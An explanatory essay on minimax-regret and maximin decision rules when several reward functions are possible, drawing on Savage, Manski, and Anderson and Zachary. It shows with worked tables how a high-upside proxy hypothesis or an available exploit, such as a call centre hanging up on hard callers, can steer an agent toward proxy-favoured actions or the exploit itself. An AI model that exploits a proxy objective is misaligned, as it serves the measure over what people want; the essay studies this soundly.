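# How high-value reward hypotheses drive minimax-regret decisions

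## Worst-case choice under several candidate reward functions

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when several situations are possible and nobody can say how likely each one is. An option's regret in a given situation is how far it falls short of the best option available, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Maximin, an older rule, picks the option whose worst result is best. Both rules came out of mathematical statistics in the 1940s and early 1950s, and economists, infrastructure planners and AI researchers now use them. In AI, the uncertainty is often about the goal itself. A designer may well doubt that a system's reward function, the formula that scores what the system does, captures what people want.

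A call centre shows how such a formula goes wrong. The manager wants callers' problems solved, but solved problems are hard to count, so the manager pays staff a bonus based on finished calls per hour. At first this works, because staff drop the small talk and memorize the common answers. After a few weeks, the quickest way left to raise the count is to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem, and the count climbs while fewer callers get help. The count is a proxy, the measured objective that stands in for what the manager really wants. The drop in callers helped is a Goodhart failure, a bad outcome by the true objective caused by optimizing hard on a proxy. The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose law people usually state as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". Hanging up is an exploit, an option that scores very high on the proxy and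 badly by the true objective.

Writing down the true objective is hard even for a willing user, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. People struggle to express the strength of their preferences as exact numbers, and a full reward function needs such a number for every action in every state. Users also tend to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a step toward other states. Regan and Boutilier therefore let the designer keep every reward function that fits what the designer knows so far. That knowledge may come from an expert's upper and lower bounds, a user's answers to questions, or observations of the user's behavior. Each of these reward functions is a hypothesis about what the user wants, and the designer needs a way to choose one course of action for all of them.

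### Two rules on one table

Suppose the call-centre manager has two options. Under "Steady", staff take the time each call needs. Under "Push", they get a bonus for every finished call. The manager also has two hypotheses about callers. On the speed hypothesis, callers mostly want to get off the phone, so the number of finished calls is very nearly the right measure. On the solutions hypothesis, they want their problems fixed. The invented values below show what each option is worth to the company, in a common unit.

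| Option | Value, speed hypothesis | Value, solutions hypothesis | Lowest value | Regret, speed | Regret, solutions | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Push | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Write $V(a,h)$ for the value of option $a$ under hypothesis $h$. Maximin picks the option that attains

$$\max_a \min_h V(a,h).$$

The regret of option $a$ under hypothesis $h$ is the value of the best available option there, minus the value of $a$:

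$$R(a,h) = \max_b V(b,h) - V(a,h).$$

Minimax regret picks the option that attains

$$\min_a \max_h R(a,h).$$

A manager who follows maximin chooses steady, because its lowest value is 4 and push's is 2. One who follows minimax regret chooses push, because its largest regret is 3 and steady's is 6. Both are pure choices, meaning the manager takes one option for certain. Whichever hypothesis is true, steady yields at least 4, and push never trails steady by more than 3. Regan and Boutilier present this second kind of guarantee as an advantage of regret. Both rules are for a manager who is unwilling to put probabilities on the hypotheses, since one who is willing could average the values instead.

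Both guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function is among the hypotheses considered. Manski (2026) states in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theory in this form covers only possibilities the decision-maker can list. A manager who never thought of the solutions hypothesis would have a table with one column of values, and both rules would pick push.

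Manski, an economist who recommends minimax regret for public policy, also observes that people confuse it with maximin, although the two rules agree only in special cases. One such case is when the best attainable value is the same under every hypothesis. Regret is then a fixed number minus the value, so the option with the smallest maximum regret also has the highest minimum value. The rules can disagree only when the best attainable value differs between hypotheses, as in the table, where it is 10 under one and 5 under the other.

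### Where the rules come from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, dates it to the 1940s, when statistical decision theory was new. Wald was interested in how a statistician should act on incomplete data, and he noticed that the problem had the same mathematical form as a two-person game against nature. He stated the rule in terms of losses, so the statistician minimizes the greatest possible loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the lowest value.

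Leonard Savage set out the regret version in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), which began as a review of Wald's book. Regan and Boutilier describe the criterion as one that Savage suggested but did not endorse, and his later account supports this. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) gives Wald much of the credit, because in Wald's typical problems the best attainable income is zero in every state, so the two rules coincide. He avoids the word "regret" as too "charged with emotion" and writes "loss" instead. He thinks the rule cannot be defended categorically and is at best a rule of thumb.

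Savage criticized Wald's version, maximin, much more strongly, using the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 unit in either case. Using it brings an injury worth −10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Under maximin the owner buys a new ladder, because the worst outcome is then −1 rather than −10. Minimax regret gives the same answer, since the new ladder's largest regret is 2 and the old ladder's is 9. The rules disagree once the owner can test the old ladder for free. If the test misses one defective ladder in a million, using the ladder after a pass still brings the expected value under "defective" slightly below −1, so under maximin the owner throws away a ladder that has passed. Savage called this absurd. Under minimax regret the owner trusts the test, because the regret of doing so is close to zero under either hypothesis.

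In the ladder example, maximin wastes information, but this one problem does not establish that minimax regret uses information well in general. According to Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw as maximin.

### Why planners prefer regret

The more common argument for regret doesn't rely on tests. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider a disaster scenario in which every decision does badly. A planner who minimizes the highest cost will then choose whichever decision is least bad in the disaster, even if the decisions barely differ there and differ greatly in the other scenarios.

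Suppose the call centre example has a third hypothesis, under which the company's main client leaves whatever the staff do, and steady is worth −50 and push −49. These are now the lowest values, so the maximin choice switches from steady to push because of a one-point difference under a hypothesis that has nothing to do with what callers want. The regrets under this hypothesis are only 1 and 0, so the maximum regrets are still 6 and 3. Although maximin is known as a cautious rule, here it leads the manager to choose the policy of hanging up on callers. It guards against an exploit only if the hypothesis that exposes the exploit is also the one with the lowest values.

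Anderson and Zachary also tested the two rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the highest cost gave an average cost of 12/35, or about 0.343, while minimax regret gave about 0.329 in simulation, roughly 4 percent lower. This setup favors minimax regret because every cost comes from the same narrow range, so neither scenario can offer a gain far larger than those in the other.

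### Shifting and scaling a hypothesis

A disaster that lowers the value of every option equally doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice. Adding a constant $c$ to every value under one hypothesis raises the values of the best option and the chosen option by $c$, so the difference between them doesn't change. Savage illustrates this with a coin-guessing game in which the player pays a tax of 10 in some states and receives a bonus of 20 in others. The player can't influence either sum, so neither affects the loss. Anderson and Zachary see a practical benefit in planning how much generating capacity Britain should build. That decision depends on scenarios about hydrogen heating, and the cost of the hydrogen network differs between scenarios but doesn't depend on the capacity chosen. A planner using regret can therefore leave out the network's cost, which a planner guarding against the highest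 total cost would need to estimate well.

The maximin choice, by contrast, can change when the same amount is added to every value under one hypothesis. If both values under the solutions hypothesis rise by 10, say because callers of that kind also bring in other business, steady is worth 4 or 15 and push is worth 10 or 12. The lowest value is now 4 for steady and 10 for push, so the maximin choice changes to push.

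Multiplying the values under one hypothesis can change the choice under both rules, even though the order of the options under each hypothesis stays the same. If the manager multiplies the values under the solutions hypothesis by 3, steady is worth 15 there and push 6. Push now has a regret of 9 under that hypothesis, which exceeds steady's regret of 6 under the other, so the minimax-regret choice moves from push to steady. The maximin choice moves from steady to push, because push's lowest value is now 6 and steady's is still 4.

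| Change to the original table | Lowest value, steady / push | Maximin choice | Largest regret, steady / push | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 2 | Steady | 6 / 3 | Push |
| Add the disaster hypothesis | −50 / −49 | Push | 6 / 3 | Push |
| Add 10 under the solutions hypothesis | 4 / 10 | Push | 6 / 3 | Push |
| Multiply by 3 under the solutions hypothesis | 4 / 6 | Push | 6 / 9 | Steady |

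This sensitivity to scale is a problem for reward functions because multiplying one by a positive number never changes which behaviour is best under it. A designer who infers rewards from watching someone behave optimally therefore learns nothing about scale from it. Regan and Boutilier assume a bounded set of reward functions. Without a bound, a designer could scale up any hypothesis under which the chosen policy is suboptimal, and the largest regret would grow without limit. The source and size of the bound can therefore determine which policy is chosen.

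### The high-upside hypothesis

Suppose push is worth 100 under the speed hypothesis instead of the 10 in the original table. Speed is now a high-upside hypothesis, meaning that some available option is far more valuable under it than the cautious ones. The maximin choice doesn't change, since push's lowest value is still 2. But steady's largest regret rises from 6 to 96, so a manager who follows minimax regret will accept a large loss under the solutions hypothesis to avoid it. Even if push's value there fell from 2 to −90, its regret would be 95, still less than steady's 96. The gain forgone under one hypothesis therefore determines how large a loss the rule accepts under the other.

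The hypothesis that the proxy is exactly right is a natural candidate to drive a minimax-regret decision. Under it, the best option is the one that optimizes the proxy hardest, and that option's value equals the highest score anyone can find a way to reach. An exploit that raises this score therefore increases the regret of every option that doesn't use it. Maximin, by contrast, gives the exploit no credit for its high score, provided that the harm it causes lowers its value under some other hypothesis in the set.

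Savage's own remarks suggest some unease about cases like this one. He found the rule acceptable, roughly, when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with the losses other serious options might bring, and he thought this happens mostly where observation takes few resources. A remaining regret of 95 against 96 is far from meeting that condition. He also considered using the rule for a group whose members hold different opinions, treating each opinion as a hypothesis. He called this "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or nearly all do. A single member who favors the proxy could therefore determine the group's choice. Savage's remedy, insofar as he had one, was to leave out opinions that almost everyone would regard as absurd, but the opinion that the measured objective is the right one is hardly absurd.

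The calculations above use an invented table with two options. Real decisions may have more options, each of which can change the regret of the others, and limits on how high rewards can be. The example doesn't establish whether, in such decisions, a high-upside hypothesis would still shift the minimax-regret choice toward the actions the proxy favours, or how strongly.

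## Choosing between a known treatment and an untested one

Manski has studied a problem since the 2000s in which we can calculate exactly how strongly a high-upside hypothesis moves the minimax-regret choice. A health agency must treat a large group of patients who look alike to their doctors. From long experience, it knows the average value per patient of the standard treatment, $a$. It knows only that the average value of a new treatment, $v$, lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, where $l < a < u$. Every value of $v$ in that range is a hypothesis. The agency may give a share $p$ of the patients the new treatment and the rest the standard one.

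### The share for the new treatment

Suppose the new treatment is better, so $v > a$. The agency's best choice would have been to give it to everyone, which yields $v$. The split yields $(1-p)a + pv$, which is $(1-p)(v-a)$ less. This shortfall grows with $v$, so it is largest at $v = u$, where it equals $(1-p)(u-a)$.

If the new treatment is worse, giving everyone the standard one would have been best. The split then has a regret of $p(a-v)$, which reaches its maximum of $p(a-l)$ when $v = l$.

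Raising $p$ shrinks the first regret and enlarges the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

$$(1-p)(u-a) = p(a-l) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{u-a}{u-l}.$$

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives this formula and points out that the share lies strictly between 0 and 1 when the agency can't tell which treatment is better. The share depends only on the ratio of the possible gain, $u-a$, to the possible loss, $a-l$.

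Under maximin, the agency gives no patients the new treatment. The lowest value of a split is $a - p(a-l)$, which falls as $p$, the share of patients given the new treatment, rises, so the agency sets $p = 0$. The upper bound doesn't appear in this expression, so the result is the same however good the new treatment might be.

The table sets $a = 0$ and $l = -10$ and raises only the upper bound.

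| Upper bound $u$ | Share, minimax regret | Average loss if $v = -10$ | Share, maximin | Pure choice, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Either |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | New treatment |
| 990 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0 | New treatment |

The harmful case is equally harmful in all three rows, but the agency accepts nearly twice the loss in the last row as in the first because the good case is better. The loss can never exceed 10, the most the new treatment can lose, but that ceiling depends only on $l$. With $l = -1{,}000$ and $u = 99{,}000$, the share is again 0.99, and the loss in the harmful case is 990.

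Optimizing hard on a doubtful proxy is like choosing the untested treatment. It is worth $u$ if the proxy is right and $l$ if the result is an exploit, while a cautious policy is worth about $a$ either way. This parallel is an inference from Manski's formula. He writes about patients, pupils and the climate, and doesn't draw it himself.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the theory of policy choice, interprets maximum regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation. In the last row, the 1 percent of patients given the known treatment would each be owed 990 if the new treatment proved excellent, and the 99 percent given the new treatment would each be owed 10 if it proved harmful. In both cases, compensation averages 9.9 per patient.

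### When the planner can't split

Often everyone must get the same treatment, because the law requires it or because there is only one decision to make. Giving everyone the standard treatment then risks a regret of $u-a$, and giving everyone the new one risks $a-l$. Minimax regret selects the new treatment only if its possible gain exceeds its possible loss, or equivalently, if the midpoint of $l$ and $u$ lies above $a$. Under the same condition, the formula for split groups gives the new treatment a share above one half. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) sets out this correspondence for the case where outcome data are missing.

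With a pure choice, everyone gets the standard treatment at $u = 9$ and the new one at $u = 11$. This jump makes a planner easy to steer. *Identification Design* (2025) proves that, in treatment problems of this kind, whoever controls what a regret-minimizing planner learns can lead the planner to any action, as long as the planner makes only pure choices. For example, if the new treatment is really worth −1, the planner adopts it given evidence that its value is between −2 and 90, but rejects it given evidence that its value is between −10 and 0.5. Both ranges contain the true value. The proof fails if the planner can randomize, because a planner who still sees a possible loss from the new treatment always keeps some probability on the standard one.

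A planner who can't split the group could instead hold a single lottery that gives everyone the new treatment with probability 0.99. The expected loss in the harmful case is still 9.9, but the actual loss is either 10 or 0. Mean regret is the same for the lottery and the split. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) covers a case in which the data carry no information about which treatment is better. Any rule that treats half the people on average then minimizes the maximum mean regret, including rules that use the uninformative data only to randomize. Averaging the square of the regret instead favors treating exactly half.

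### The probability that the rule implies

A share of 0.99 is closer to reflecting doubt about the good case than confidence in it. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) uses a standard result that treats the decision as a game against nature, in which nature's gain is the planner's regret. In any equilibrium of that game, the planner's strategy is a minimax-regret rule and nature's strategy is the prior, or set of starting probabilities, that is least favourable to the planner.

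To find it, let nature put probability $q$ on the good case, $v = u$, and the rest on the harmful case, $v = l$. A planner who knows $q$ expects a regret of $q(u-a)$ from the standard treatment and $(1-q)(a-l)$ from the new one, and picks whichever is smaller. Nature does best by making them equal:

$$q = \frac{a-l}{u-l}.$$

For the three upper bounds in the table, $q$ is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The least favourable prior gives the good case less weight as it gets better, because with more weight on it the planner would choose the new treatment and have little regret.

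At $u = 990$, the new treatment's expected value under this prior is $0.01 \times 990 - 0.99 \times 10 = 0$, the same as the standard treatment's. The new treatment is therefore better on average only if the good case has more than a 1 percent chance. A planner with this prior would be indifferent among all splits, and a share of 0.99 is the one that minimizes the maximum expected regret across all priors. If the good case has a 10 percent chance, the new treatment is worth 90 per patient on average, which maximin gives up by choosing the standard treatment. If the chance is one in a thousand, the new treatment is worth about −9, and minimax regret loses nearly that much. A planner who uses minimax regret to avoid stating probabilities cannot tell which of these cases applies.

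### Manski's examples and his defence

One of Manski's 2009 examples is an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone it infects unless they get the right treatment. There are two treatments, nobody knows which one works, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole community or no one, while giving each treatment to half the community saves exactly half. Maximin and minimax regret both recommend the split here, because the best attainable outcome is full survival whichever treatment works.

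In a second example, a school district knows that its pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. It is considering a summer preparatory programme whose effect is unknown, so the average with the programme could be anything from 0 to 4. The minimax-regret formula assigns the programme to $(4-2.7)/4 = 0.325$ of the pupils, while maximin assigns it to none.

Outcomes in both examples have a ceiling, since nobody can complete more than four grades or survive more than once. This limits how strongly the minimax-regret rule favors the untested treatment. If the standard treatment has value $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule assigns a share $1-a$ of patients to a wholly untested treatment, and the worst-case loss is $a(1-a)$, which is never more than a quarter of the scale. The share gets close to 1 only if the standard treatment is already close to the worst possible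 result, when patients have little to lose. A reward function has no such ceiling unless its designer imposes one, so the upper bound can rise while the value of the cautious option stays well above the lower bound.

Manski's 2026 paper on inductive risk argues for minimax regret mainly as an alternative to hypothesis testing, the usual way of judging a new drug. By convention, a test allows a 5 percent chance of adopting a drug that is no better than the old one, but a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing one that is better. It also ignores how much patients lose from either mistake. Regret treats both errors alike and multiplies the probability of each by the size of the loss. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski 2026) applies this to a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 patients. Its investigators had accepted a 17 percent chance of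 missing a 5-point gain in survival, which amounts to a regret of 0.0085. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret that low.

Manski calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative" in the same paper. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he argues for minimax regret on the grounds that a decision with small maximum regret is close to optimal whatever the truth is. This argument holds only when the maximum regret is small, which was Savage's condition too. A maximum regret of 9.9 is small compared with a possible gain of 990, but it is almost as large as the agency's possible loss of 10.

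The defence also takes the list of hypotheses as given, but a single doubtful hypothesis can set the upper bound. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) argue that a list on which each state is either in or out is too rigid. They give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and weight the welfare in that state accordingly. Suppose the list holds only the two extreme cases, and the good one, at $u = 990$, gets a membership of 0.1. Its weighted gain falls to 99 and the share of patients given the new treatment falls to $99/109$, or about 0.91, so most patients still get the new treatment despite heavy doubt about the good case.

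### Repeated trials

In the school example, the district can revise its decision each year by reapplying the formula with the first pupils' results. In Manski's scenario, 90 percent of pupils on the programme complete their first year of high school, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9 grades, and the share of pupils assigned to the programme rises to 0.4. As later results narrow the range, the share rises to 0.5, 0.7 and finally 1, when the district learns that the programme yields 3.1 grades, compared with 2.7 under the existing policy. A district following maximin would have put no pupils on the programme and so would never have narrowed the range from 0 to 4. Manski argues in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that a society that defers to existing policy may never learn which innovations are good.

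Repeated decisions strengthen the case for trying options that might be excellent. Suppose a planner chooses one treatment for everyone each year for $T$ years, and a single year's use reveals the new treatment's value exactly. The standard treatment has value $a$, and the new one's value lies between $l$ and $u$. Never trying the new treatment has a maximum regret of $T(u-a)$, while trying it in the first year and dropping it if it is harmful has a maximum regret of $a-l$. A minimax-regret planner who cannot randomize therefore tries it whenever $T(u-a)$ exceeds $a-l$. With $a = 0$, $l = -10$ and $u = 1$, the planner keeps the standard treatment if one year remains, but tries the new one if twenty years remain, because the possible gain is then 20 and the possible loss is still 10. If the planner can randomize, the probability of a trial rises from $1/11$, about 0.09, to $20/30$, about 0.67.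 Adding years increases the possible gain but not the possible loss, so it has the same effect as raising the upper bound.

Results in real trials are noisy, and one year of them won't show for certain which treatment is better. A common method for such problems is to choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its average result so far plus a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as results come in. Machine-learning researchers call this optimism. It works because an overrated option keeps getting chosen, and each bad result lowers its bound until another option has a higher one. If an option is instead underrated and nobody tries it again, there are no new results to correct the mistake.

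All of this assumes that the planner can stop the new treatment. If one year on it does harm that recurs in every later year, the possible loss is $T(a-l)$. The number of years then cancels out, and the probability of a trial is back at 0.09. If the damage also spreads beyond the people in the trial, a small trial no longer limits it. In Manski's example of carbon emissions, a government could vary its rules across firms and households, but emissions anywhere affect the whole planet's climate. Even in the school example, stopping limits the errors but doesn't undo them. If the programme had stopped every pupil on it from completing a grade, the first group would have lost an average of 0.88 grades per pupil. After one year the district would have known only that the programme yields at most 3 grades, so the formula would still have put a tenth of the second group on it, at an average loss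 of 0.27. Later groups would have lost nothing, because after two years the most the programme could yield is 2 grades, fewer than the old treatment's 2.7.

The trial must also measure what the planner cares about. Manski complains that medical trials are often too short for this, so researchers record cholesterol and blood pressure instead of heart attacks. Similarly, a pilot of the call centre's bonus scheme that recorded only finished calls would seem to confirm the optimist's view every week, even if that view were wrong.

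### Learning from a fixed set of data

When a randomized trial has tested both treatments on outcomes with a limited range, and no more data can be collected before choosing, Manski reports that the minimax-regret choice is close to picking the treatment with the better average outcome. He uses an early COVID-19 trial in which 19 of 99 patients given a pair of drugs died, against 25 of 100 on standard care. The investigators reported no benefit because the difference wasn't statistically significant, whereas picking the better average would have meant giving the drugs. A difference of six deaths could easily be due to chance, so the example shows how the two approaches differ but is weak evidence of which one was right about the drugs.

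If only one treatment has data, high-value hypotheses about the other again influence the decision. The 2025 paper on fictitious play proves that the planner should then give the tested treatment a probability equal to its observed success rate. If it helped 30 of 100 patients, it gets probability 0.3 and the untested treatment gets 0.7. This is the share formula with the observed success rate in place of the known value $a$.

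*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies the general version with any number of options, each of which has at least some data. Each option's score is its average result plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it appears in the data, and the option with the highest score is selected. A positive $\alpha$ is optimistic, a negative one is pessimistic, and zero is neutral. If one option averages 0.6 over 10,000 trials and another averages 0.5 over four, their scores with $\alpha = 0.7$ are 0.607 and 0.85, so the optimistic rule selects the barely tested option. With $\alpha = -0.7$ the scores are 0.593 and 0.15, so the pessimistic rule selects the familiar one.

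Xiao and colleagues prove that all of these rules are minimax optimal in regret for a certain range of $\alpha$. "Optimal" is looser here than in Manski's formula, and means that a rule's largest regret is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any rule can achieve. Both quantities depend mainly on the amount of data on the least-observed option, which no choice of $\alpha$ can change. The constant is also so large that, with two options, the guaranteed limit on regret stays above 1, the maximum possible regret in this setting, until each option has roughly 200 observations.

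The result doesn't show that a high upside is harmless. Xiao and colleagues assume that every option's true average lies between 0 and 1, so no hypothesis can offer a gain of 990. They also assume the data record the true reward with random noise, which rules out a proxy that is wrong in the same direction every time.

Which rule does better on a particular problem depends on what the data cover. If they include a good option and no bad ones, the pessimist chooses the good one while the optimist chooses a worse, untested one. If they cover only bad options, the optimist does better. In simulations with two options, each approach was best about half the time, and as the number of options grew, pessimism was best in nearly all cases. Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule that does well on one problem, there is another problem where its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than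 necessary.

One standard that does separate the rules judges regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option. Pessimism is nearly optimal by this standard, while the optimistic and neutral rules can do arbitrarily badly. To see why, suppose each option's true value lies within some margin of its average in the data, and the margin can differ between options. The pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest lower bound, so its shortfall is at most twice the best option's margin. The optimistic rule picks the option with the highest upper bound, so its shortfall is at most twice the margin of the option it chose. This guarantee is weakest for options with wide margins, which the optimistic rule tends to choose.

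## What an exploit does to the choice among the other options

In the treatment problem, the planner used the high-upside option more as its upside grew. But an exploit can change a decision even when nobody uses it. This requires at least three options, as in the following example with invented numbers.

An agent's designer considers two hypotheses, that the proxy is right and that it is wrong. The agent can take a cautious option A, an option B that leans toward the proxy, or an exploit E. In the call centre, A could mean giving each call the time it needs, B keeping every call short, and E hanging up on anyone with a difficult problem. X is E's score on the proxy, which is also E's true value if the proxy is right.

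| Option | Value if the proxy is right | Value if the proxy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 4 | 9 |
| B, proxy-leaning | 8 | 3 |
| E, exploit | X | −10 |

Maximin picks A for every value of X, because A's lowest value is 4, B's is 3 and E's is −10 at best.

Minimax regret picks A too when E isn't available. If the proxy is right, A falls 4 short of B, and if it is wrong, B falls 6 short of A. Suppose the agent then finds E, with X = 20. E becomes the best option if the proxy is right, so A falls 16 short there and B falls 12 short. If the proxy is wrong, A and B have the same regrets as before, and E falls 19 short. The largest regrets are 16 for A, 12 for B and 19 for E, so the choice moves from A to B. The agent doesn't take E, but because E is available, the designer gets 3 instead of 9 if the proxy is wrong.

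The agent chooses A until X reaches 10. Above 10, A's regret of X − 4 exceeds B's regret of 6, so the agent chooses B. Above 27, B's regret of X − 8 exceeds E's regret of 19, so the agent chooses the exploit, E.

### How E changes the comparison between A and B

E raises the best achievable value under the proxy hypothesis from 8 to X, so the regret of both A and B under that hypothesis rises by X − 8. A is still worth 4 less than B if the proxy is right, and B is still worth 6 less than A if it is wrong.

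The choice changes because the rule depends only on each option's largest regret. Without E, A's largest regret comes from the proxy hypothesis and B's from the other hypothesis, so both influence the comparison. Once X passes 14, B's largest regret also comes from the proxy hypothesis, and the rule ranks A and B by proxy score alone. At X = 20, the agent would choose B over A even if, when the proxy is wrong, B were worth as little as −6 and A were worth 9. With more options, raising X would cause the rule to rank more of them by proxy score.

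At X = 20, minimax regret picks B when A, B and E are all available, but it picks A when the choice is only between A and B or only between A and E. With two options and two hypotheses, the rule picks the option with the higher total value, which is the same as treating the hypotheses as equally likely. The totals are 13 for A, 11 for B and 10 for E.

B is not the best option on average under any probabilities. It beats A only if the proxy has more than a 60 percent chance of being right, but E beats B whenever that chance is above 52 percent. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three options and three scenarios, in which no set of probabilities leads to the minimax-regret choice. They use it to argue against the common belief that a minimax rule, because it treats all scenarios alike, should give much the same answer as assigning equal probabilities.

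### If the agent can randomize

If the agent can randomize, it never takes B in this case, but it sometimes takes the exploit. It takes E with probability $16/(16+19) = 16/35$, about 0.46, and A otherwise, which makes its expected regret about 8.7 under both hypotheses. This is well below the maximum regret of 12 from always taking B. B gets no probability because a lottery between A and E can beat it under both hypotheses. For example, taking A with probability 3/4 and E with probability 1/4 is worth 8 if the proxy is right, the same as B, and 4.25 if it is wrong, compared with B's 3.

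The table gives the choices for several values of X. The last column gives the randomized choice's average value if the proxy is wrong.

| X | Largest regret, A / B / E | Pure choice | Probabilities, A / B / E | Average value, proxy wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E unavailable | 4 / 6 / – | A | 0.60 / 0.40 / – | 6.6 |
| 9 | 5 / 6 / 19 | A | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 8 / 6 / 19 | B | 0.20 / 0.80 / 0 | 4.2 |
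| 20 | 16 / 12 / 19 | B | 0.54 / 0 / 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 26 / 22 / 19 | E | 0.42 / 0 / 0.58 | −2.0 |
| 100 | 96 / 92 / 19 | E | 0.17 / 0 / 0.83 | −6.9 |

At X = 12, the agent never takes E, but B's probability is twice what it would be without E. An unused option can therefore still affect the choice among the others when the agent randomizes. Randomizing makes the change gradual at first, whereas the pure choice jumps at X = 10. E gets some probability as soon as X passes 14, though a pure choice would not select it until X = 27. From about X = 17, E's probability is $(X-4)/(X+15)$, the formula for splitting patients between two treatments, with 19 as the possible loss.

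### Lemma 1

The effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Anderson and Zachary prove in their Lemma 1 that if an option $y$ is strictly the best in at least one scenario $k$, adding a suitable extra option $z$ will make $y$ the minimax-regret choice. They work with costs, but the idea is easier to follow with values.

1. In scenario $k$, let $z$ beat $y$ by a gap $G$. The regret of $y$ there is now $G$, and every other original option has a larger regret, because $y$ was strictly the best of them.
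2. Make $G$ larger than any regret $y$ has in the other scenarios, so that $G$ is the largest regret of $y$.
3. In every other scenario, make $z$ so bad that it falls short of the best option by more than $G$. This rules out $z$ itself.

Every option except $y$ now has a largest regret above $G$, so the rule picks $y$. Anderson and Zachary's 2022 proof uses a gap equal to the highest cost in the table minus the largest of the scenarios' lowest costs. This gap can be too small when the lowest cost differs a lot between scenarios, but the lemma holds for any gap that meets the conditions above.

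With X = 20, E fits this recipe. It beats B by 12 if the proxy is right, which is more than B's regret of 6 under the other hypothesis, and it falls 19 short if the proxy is wrong. An option that fits the recipe is excellent in one scenario and terrible in all the others, as an exploit is when one of the scenarios is that the proxy is right. This connection is an inference from Anderson and Zachary's lemma, since they write about infrastructure and don't discuss exploits.

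They worry that firms could game the planner's choice if the firms propose the projects. A firm whose project is the best in just one scenario could get it approved by also proposing a decoy that does far better than any other project in that scenario and badly in all the others. The planner would reject the decoy, so the firm would never have to build it.

The same can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the result. In one of their examples, a planner can carry out any combination of projects X, Y and Z, and the cost of each project doesn't depend on whether the others go ahead. The minimax-regret choice is Y alone when all three are on offer, but X and Y together when Z isn't. Z pays off in only one scenario, the only one where X loses money. Making Z available raises the best achievable result in that scenario, which increases the regret there of every plan without Z and makes plans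 that include X look worse. Whether X goes ahead therefore depends on whether Z is available, even though the planner doesn't choose Z in either case.

Lemma 1 applies to any scenario, so it doesn't favor the proxy. An exploit shifts the choice toward the proxy only if no option is equally extreme in the other direction. Suppose the agent also finds an option F worth −10 if the proxy is right and 25 if it is wrong. With E at X = 20, the largest regrets are now 16 for A, 22 for B, 35 for E and 30 for F, so the choice returns to A.

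### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret violates what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a preference between two options not change when a third option appears, disappears or changes in value. This happens because regret is measured against the best available option, and a new option can become the best. Maximin satisfies the requirement because an option's lowest value doesn't depend on what else is available. An agent that averages over hypotheses with fixed probabilities also satisfies it.

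Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calls this a dubious property and says the preference between two decisions then depends "somewhat illogically" on the rest of the decision set. He also notes that adding or removing an option changes the other options' regrets only if that option is the best in some scenario. In the example, E has no effect on the choice as long as X is 8 or less, however badly E does if the proxy is wrong.

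Anderson and Zachary consider replacing the maximum with another continuous function of the regrets that never falls when a regret rises. They prove that, with at least three options, any such rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives must be equivalent to minimizing expected cost for some set of probabilities. Changing a third option can add the same amount to the regrets of the other two under one scenario, and independence means this must never reverse their order. A weighted sum of regrets meets this condition because both sums rise equally, but the maximum can violate it because the added amount can change which regret is largest. A designer who turned to regret to avoid stating probabilities would therefore have to state them to use a rule that satisfies independence.

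Minimax regret's choices between pairs of options can even form a cycle. Suppose $x$ is worth 2, 1 and 0 in three scenarios, $y$ is worth 0, 2 and 1, and $z$ is worth 1, 0 and 2. Between two options, minimax regret picks the one with the largest advantage in any single scenario, so it picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this kind of dependence because it can make the final choice vary with the order in which the decision-maker eliminates options. An agent choosing among A, B and E at X = 20 picks A if it eliminates E before comparing A and B, but picks B if it compares all three at once.

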